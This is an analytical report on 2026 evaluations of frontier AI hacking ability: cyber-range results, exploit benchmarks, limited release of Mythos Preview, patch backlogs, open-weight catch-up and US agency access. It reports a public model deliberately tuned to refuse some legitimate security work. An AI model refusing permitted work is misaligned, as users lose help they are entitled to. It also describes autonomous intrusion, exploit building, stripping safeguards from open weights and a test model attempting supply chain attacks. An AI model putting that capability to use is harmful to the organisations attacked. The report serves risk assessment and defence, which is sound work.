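Tests of hacking ability need to measure finding flaws, building exploits and carrying out a whole attack separately, because a model can be much better at one than at the others. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that most public benchmarks test single skills and leave out the structure of a real attack.

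### The UK AISI's first test

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, using both short tasks and a long simulated attack. The short ones were capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any at the top level, "expert", which is meant for people with more than ten years' experience. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. That score probably comes from a small number of tasks, because a 70-task version of the suite has only eight at expert level, according to the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

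The long test, which the UK AISI calls "The Last Ones", was a cyber range, a simulated network for testing a whole attack. It has about 20 machines, and the attacker must get through 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the work involved, which includes exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

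Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three it finished.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on equipment that runs physical processes. The model got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment at sites such as water plants and power stations.

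The ranges were also easier than many real networks. They had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The UK AISI concluded that, once it had that access, Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own. The AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

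The test may have understated the model's ability in one respect. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, which would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker willing to spend more would probably have got further.

### What ten attempts can show

At the end of April, the UK AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on the day of the briefings. Axios reported that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Many people concluded that the two models were about equal, including in a short Schneier on Security post, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (13 May 2026).

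The UK AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and an updated figure for GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to read 6 successes against 3 as "twice as good". A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete if the testers could repeat the test forever. A model with a true rate of 7% would still complete three or more of ten attempts about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 65% would complete three or fewer about as often. Three successes in ten therefore fit any true rate between about 7% and 65%, which statisticians call a 95% confidence interval. The table gives intervals calculated the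 same way for the other results, including two from a harder range that the UK AISI used in late 2026.

| Model | Range | Completed | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
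| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones mostly overlap. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good, so a direct comparison is better. Together, the models succeeded in nine of twenty attempts, six for one and three for the other. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

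GPT-5.5 never completed Cooling Tower, which is some evidence that it was the weaker model. But a model with a true success rate of 31% would still fail ten times in a row about one time in forty. Even with both ranges combined, two equally good models would differ by this much about 7% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview did better, but the counts alone aren't enough to rank the models. They also don't show that GPT-5.5 was just as good, which is what many people concluded from the first results.

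### Two versions and a low ceiling

Part of the disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI calls "early" and "April" in its June review of the public evidence. The early version was an internal one from before the model was finished, and some of the first outside results came from it. Anthropic gave the stronger April version to the Project Glasswing partners. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so people who called the two models equal had read those results correctly, but the results were for a weaker version than the one Anthropic was restricting.

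Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models. The UK AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, it was 16 minutes. In February the UK AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded even the faster trend.

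Nobody could tell how much better the new models were, because the tests had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth once the UK AISI removed a limit on how many tokens it could use. Since both models could solve all six, these tasks can't show which model is better.

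Tests start to understate improvements well before models reach a perfect score. Researchers often model test results with an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near the top. On a standard curve of this kind, an improvement that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a hard test would raise it only from 95% to 98% on an easy one. Faulty questions make this worse because they can keep even a perfect solver below 100%.

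### Building exploits

Two new benchmarks in the spring were hard enough to reveal differences between the models. Both show the model a real software flaw that developers have already patched, so neither tests whether the model can find one.

ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8's normal protections stay on during the tests. Older benchmarks often stopped once a model had shown that a flaw existed. ExploitBench divides the rest of the attack into 16 abilities, ending with running any code the attacker chooses. Software checks each ability and repeats the hardest checks under varying conditions so that a model can't pass with a lucky guess.

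Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview reached the top of this ladder on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard set-up. The only other scoreboard entry to reach the top, on two flaws, relied on a company's private software around the model. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built a reliable exploit where the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed the approach it used with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

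ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs. A model has two hours to use each flaw to run forbidden code and retrieve a secret. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. With this many tasks, chance is no longer a serious explanation for the gap. The results fit true success rates of about 15% to 20% for Mythos Preview and 1% to 3% for Opus 4.6.

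Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym, but the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack at all. At the midpoint of that estimate, the model exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, within two hours each. However, the benchmark's standard set-up switches off some common protections, which makes the task easier than attacking an up-to-date system.

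These results are more trustworthy than those from Anthropic's own Firefox test because academic researchers designed the benchmarks and OpenAI's models were also tested on them. Anthropic still ran the Claude models itself, but for ExploitBench it gave the complete records to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It adapted its general index of AI capabilities, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. A good score on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than the same score on an easy one, and the index can compare models even though none has taken every test.

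When Epoch AI plotted the scores by date, the best models since early 2025 lay close to a straight line. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). At the earlier pace, a model with its score would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The two intervals overlap between three and five months, so the index doesn't prove that the gap between the models was large. Most of the other evidence for a large gap comes from the exploit benchmarks, and Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at building exploits. The index isn't separate from this evidence, because much of Mythos Preview's lead in it comes from big gains on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK AISI's ranges and an Anthropic benchmark of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency.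 The index also uses many scores that the developers reported themselves.

Epoch AI had to make several judgements about faulty tasks. For instance, it set the highest possible score on ExploitGym at 65% because many of the flaws can't be exploited, though it found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The index also leaves out the newer Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower because the UK AISI had not published the average number of steps. Including them would probably have raised the model's score.

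An estimate of seven months also helps explain why sceptics such as Cal Newport could look at the same model and see steady progress. Models had been getting better at hacking quickly for over a year, and on the old trend they would have reached Mythos Preview's abilities several months later anyway. That is a large jump for a single release, but a short time compared with the years many small organisations need to replace old equipment.

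### The strongest models of late 2026

By the summer, The Last Ones was almost too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 completed nearly all of it on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The UK AISI had been building harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not plant a route for attackers. On 1 December, the UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

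Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

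Zero Energy removed the planted path that weakened the April test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that there was still no security team watching the network, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The UK AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Even so, a model that broke into a well-secured network in 12 out of 12 attempts is clearly more capable than one that finished a weakly secured network in 3 out of 10. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

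*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, describes a similar jump. On a benchmark of complete attacks, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI put on general sale in September, succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell in April, had scored 29.2%, about half of GPT-6 Astra's rate, on a slightly different set of the same scenarios.

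GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench. The security company Penligent cautioned that this doesn't mean the model can break into every real system, and Irregular's results support the warning. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model did not succeed against any fully hardened target and failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges.

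It had also barely improved at avoiding detection, succeeding on 52% of Irregular's tasks for this skill, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AISI's ranges don't test this skill when they have no penalty for raising alarms. Getting noticed half the time makes a model that breaks in easily much less dangerous to an organisation with people watching its network, but no less dangerous to a small utility that has nobody to respond to an alarm.

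### Finding flaws on a fixed budget

The evidence clearly shows that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits, as Anthropic claimed. It is much less clear how many more flaws it could find than an older model for the same money.

Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Anthropic has one based on open-source projects, but outsiders can't examine it. On it, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, a model released after Opus 4.6. The benchmark gives credit for exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

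The rise in published vulnerabilities that spring doesn't show how large the jump was either, because the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look, and Anthropic's credits paid for a lot of searching. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models such as Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but its claim also covered OpenAI's models. If the partners had spent the same amount on Opus 4.6, they might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE's small models and the curl scan suggest that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws.

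Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still matter a great deal. If a team can check 50 reports a week and half are wrong, it confirms 25 real flaws. If only one in ten is wrong, it confirms 45, even though the model is no better at spotting flaws. An attacker gains less, since a single usable flaw may be enough.

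A fair test would give each model the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark comes fairly close. It gives models a goal to achieve against real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. That model was slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 overall. On a later version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and its successful runs were much cheaper, assuming the same price per token.

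That is good evidence that models got better at finding flaws during the second half of 2026. But a model must usually exploit a flaw to solve a challenge, so some of the gain may come from better exploitation. Irregular's comparison also covers only the two OpenAI models, so the size of Mythos Preview's advance in finding flaws is unknown.

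## Whether limited release gave defenders a head start

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix important software before attackers had an equally good model. The defenders' head start is the time between their getting an ability and attackers getting an equivalent one, minus the time defenders need to check a flaw, write a patch and install it.

A limited release can give a large company a head start without giving one to a small utility that installs patches more slowly. Suppose attackers get a similar model after seven months, and a software company finds a flaw on the first day. The company spends a month checking the flaw and two weeks writing a patch, and a careful customer installs the patch within another month. That customer is safe four and a half months before attackers could find the flaw. A water utility that updates its equipment once a year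 might install the same patch six and a half months after attackers get their model.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 of Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Between April and July, partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities of all severities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these vulnerabilities were rated high or critical.

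The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is hard to trust because partners with many findings may have been more willing to answer. The figure also counts flaws that partners verified, and these remain dangerous until someone fixes them.

Anthropic publishes better figures for open-source software. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives the number of patches in May, and VulnCheck counted the reports maintainers had received by then. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

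| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, maintainers received roughly 3,500 more reports and fixed about 530 flaws. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check may be mistaken.

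The delay starts before maintainers hear of a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw once they have a report, but several told Anthropic that they had too much to do, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

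Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases did no harm, but they show that other people, possibly including attackers, can find the same flaws while a report waits for review.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that "almost none" of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic has since published far more detail, but it partly agrees with him about the results, writing on 8 October that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

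Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers do. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox vulnerabilities it found with Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, so defenders could get at least some of the benefit without a restricted model.

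### The rise in published vulnerabilities

Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVE catalogue entries for 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Software companies usually publish an entry for their own product when they have a fix ready, so these entries are better evidence of repairs than the partners' totals.

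Higher spending could explain much of the rise. If a company increases its spending on finding flaws from $1 million to $3.6 million a year, and each dollar finds as many flaws as before, its entries will rise by 260% without any improvement in its tools. Anthropic, through its credits, and OpenAI both paid for extra searches. Epoch AI's count also has no comparison group of similar companies that lacked the model.

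Users benefit from a fix whether it came from a better model or a bigger budget. But if the budget mattered more than the model, Anthropic could have paid for the same searches with models already on the market. Withholding Mythos Preview would then have done little to help defenders find flaws, though it would still have kept attackers from using the model to build exploits.

The partners' accounts are favourable but don't separate the two explanations. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's rate of false alarms better than human testers'. Amazon Web Services said the model was better than earlier ones and helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code.

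Palo Alto Networks called frontier models, including OpenAI's, "exceptionally effective" at finding vulnerabilities. Its latest release before Anthropic's May update contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Both Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare noticed that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them choose which minor flaws to fix.

### How long attackers had to wait

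Anthropic's competitors caught up quickly, but they put safeguards on the models they sold to the public. The table shows when comparable or stronger models became available and the obstacles attackers faced in using them.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Time since 7 April | Obstacle for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 16 days | OpenAI's filters and monitoring |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 9 weeks | Safeguards that block most security work |
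| September | GPT-6 Astra | 5 months | OpenAI's filters and monitoring |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights | 7 months | None that lasts, because users can remove safeguards |

GPT-5.5 did not fully match Mythos Preview, because the version partners received was much better at building exploits. GPT-6 Astra was clearly stronger than Mythos Preview, so an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards would have had a better model by September. Other attackers would have had to wait for an open-weight model.

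Open-weight models matter most for this question because nobody can monitor or recall a copy that a criminal has downloaded. They are also cheap. The UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed models. The AISI regards the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as the time defenders have to prepare. In July it estimated this at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

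Lee and Barry (2026) reached a similar estimate in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks. The two estimates rely on different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't mean the gap had grown.

An average gap might not have applied to Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the trend. The UK AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match that jump. Open-weight models matched it in the autumn. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the two models did about equally well on three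 new cyber ranges.

Claude Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so attackers probably had a model as good as Mythos Preview about seven months after it was announced. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, and this one arrived after about five. The comparison covers attacks on simulated networks, so an open-weight model could still be worse at finding unknown flaws in real software.

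*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restriction moot. Judging by the UK AISI's tests, this was premature. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by then, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only about as good as the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks. The evidence from November on fits Uren's conclusion much better.

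The seven-month figure also depends on only approved organisations having had access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) and later reports revealed that a small group of outsiders had access through a contractor's environment from the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating, but does not seem to have published its findings.

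*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. He offered no direct evidence, but if he was right, the limited release gave defenders little or no head start over at least one capable attacker.

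### What attackers did with AI

Attackers were using AI during those seven months. Google told Congress in June about criminals who had used AI to help develop a zero-day exploit. HaystackID, a company that handles data for legal and security cases, cited research by the security firm Sysdig on attackers who used an AI agent after breaking into a system in late May.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese attackers had used largely autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a government contractor and was urging the United States to invest more in AI for both attack and defence. None of these reports shows that the attackers had abilities equal to Mythos Preview's. But victims often can't tell which model an intruder used, so the lack of such a report is only weak evidence that no attacker had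 them.

Attackers can benefit from what defenders find without having an equally capable model, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues tested this with Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026). Mozilla publishes security fixes in its code before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users of those releases were exposed even if they installed every update on the day it came out.

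The danger lasts much longer for anyone who updates slowly. If a manufacturer fixes 50 flaws in a pump controller and a utility doesn't install the update, attackers can learn about flaws that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. For that utility, the search for flaws could do more harm than good.

Patches are also harder to install quickly when many arrive at once. In October, so many critical disclosures arrived together that people in the industry began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He read reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but overworked staff take longer to install patches, which shortens the head start.

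### From fifty organisations to three tiers

Anthropic widened access in several steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access (cited in SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

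In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Because it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, Anthropic gave up some precision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might also refuse some legitimate security work.

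Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions, except when a government export order interrupted access. In August Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 would run inside security products, so customers would receive suggested patches or alerts but couldn't ask the model for an exploit. The company also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security.

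In October Anthropic introduced three tiers, as Claims Journal reported. All of them include Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5:

- The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers can apply, and so can researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before.
- The Red Team tier adds authorised simulated attacks, and only organisations can apply.
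- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for the Glasswing members and a few others that test safety-critical systems.

Mythos 5.2, a later version, also went only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies had largely converged by November. Both companies sold a very capable general model to the public with safeguards and checked who could use a more permissive one. Anthropic had moved towards OpenAI's approach by accepting applications and creating tiers. OpenAI now limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected businesses, which was closer to Anthropic's approach, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in April.

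OpenAI and Anthropic had even reversed positions on access for individual researchers. An independent researcher with a good record could apply to Anthropic for a Mythos-class model, while OpenAI's tier for individuals kept the standard safeguards on its newest models. But they still differed in how much they trusted their safeguards. OpenAI had sold Astra to the public despite rating its hacking ability Critical, and Anthropic kept its strongest security models for vetted users.

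This convergence doesn't show which policy was right in April. Anthropic could release Fable 5 in June partly because it had spent the spring working on safeguards. OpenAI had more reason to restrict GPT-6 Cyber than GPT-5.4-Cyber because the newer model was far more capable.

### Whether the large firms' protection reached everyone else

Critics objected that Glasswing protected the organisations that needed help least. HaystackID wrote that defenders outside the programme "inherit the threat model without the tool". Lindner likewise expected AI attacks to hurt smaller companies most, because they might not be able to keep up. Anthropic replied that its partners' software runs everywhere, so fixing it reduces the risk for billions of people.

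Anthropic had a good practical reason to start with software makers. A water utility that used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its control equipment would usually still have to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch. It would also need someone to sort through the model's findings, and many utilities have nobody to do that.

The benefit reaches users easily when software updates itself. Firefox users got Mozilla's fixes without having to know about Mythos Preview. It is much harder for a utility to benefit if its staff can install updates only when they shut down a pump, or if the manufacturer no longer supports the equipment. A supplier's patches also don't correct a weak password or a badly configured network.

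The June expansion only partly addressed the critics' concerns. Many of the new partners were again suppliers of widely used software. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than any small town's utility serves.

Power and water systems got direct help in October, six months after the announcement, when Anthropic enlisted eleven companies, including CrowdStrike and Hitachi, to help defend them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quoted a warning that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Open-weight models caught up in November, so most utilities had little time to benefit.

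Limited release therefore probably gave a head start to companies that repair their own code and to customers whose software updates itself. Most open-source projects gained much less, since only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch by November. There is no good evidence yet that small utilities gained anything.

### Data that would settle the question

For each serious flaw, software makers could publish the dates when they found it, released a patch and saw most customers install it. Anthropic's dashboard covers some of the early steps for open-source software but can't show whether anyone installed the patch. Many companies can see which versions their customers run, so they could supply the installation dates without revealing anything about the flaws. Investigators could then compare all these dates with the date of the first known attack on each flaw.

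To measure how far attackers have caught up, researchers could give Kimi K3.1 Pro the April version of the code and a fixed budget, then count how many of Mythos Preview's findings it reproduces. If it found most of them, defenders gained time on every flaw they had fixed by November, but attackers could now easily find the thousands still unpatched. If it found few, defenders would still have some of their head start. The same test with Opus 4.6 would show how many of the flaws defenders could have found in April without Mythos Preview.

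## Which government agencies could use and test the models

Small utilities that can't run a frontier model themselves depend on others for help, much of which CISA is supposed to provide. In April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House committee that oversees CISA, the agency reportedly did not have Mythos Preview. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military and intelligence networks, was already using it.

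### Who had Mythos Preview in April

Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, the main source on this, cites two unnamed people who said CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with the model. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. Earlier that month, an Anthropic official had told Axios that the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do. Without access to the model, CISA could not check the company's claims.

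In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, the government did not dispute that Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company got the model, and had later given government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Agency | Position in April | Evidence |
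|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using the model | Axios, without naming a source, and news reports that the court cited |
| CAISI | Testing the model | Axios, which wrote only that it was "reportedly" doing so |
| CISA | Briefed, but without access | Two unnamed people who spoke to Axios |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access | Axios, without naming a source |
| NASA | Starting to use the model | News reports that the court cited |

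The evidence about the NSA became stronger in June, when an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test government systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

OpenAI had a simpler relationship with the government. In February it had announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, and federal agencies could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber through the same vetting as companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI had voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models for national security risks before release.

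### CISA's losses

CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April, and President Trump proposed cutting up to $707 million from its next budget. Nick Andersen, its acting director, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration had also moved some of CISA's influence over policy to the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross was one of the officials negotiating wider access to Mythos Preview for civilian agencies.

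The reason for CISA's exclusion was never made clear. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model. Another possible reason is the government's quarrel with Anthropic. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products in February, leaders of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, told staff to block Anthropic's tools on the department's network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* had suspended the ban by late March, so the ban should not have stopped CISA from getting the model in April, but officials may still have been wary of dealing with Anthropic.

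The gap mattered because security teams at power companies, banks and water systems often look to CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first. A utility might receive a hundred patches in a month and have time to install only ten. CISA could give better advice on which to choose if it had seen which kinds of flaw the model exploits easily. The NSA could share what it learned, but some of that would be secret, and the NSA can also use unpatched flaws itself.

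### The dispute behind the supply chain label

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Defense officials did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations.

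On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

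The designation bars much less than those announcements did. Congress wrote the law for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert sensitive military technology. It lets the secretary exclude a company from supplying the department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops, either directly or through a contractor. It does not let him stop other agencies from using Claude or stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

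Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about weapons and surveillance, and neither use involved searching software for flaws. In January, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had allowed offensive cyber operations. The dispute was hindering work that both sides wanted.

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had given its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, so the NSA's use of Mythos Preview seems to contradict department policy. The grace period explains why older versions of Claude were still running in April, but not why the NSA would take on a new model. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported on 29 April that agencies, including the Pentagon, could still use Anthropic's models while the lawsuits continued. It also reported that some officials thought the fight with Anthropic was counterproductive, while key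 people at the Pentagon would not give way.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first.

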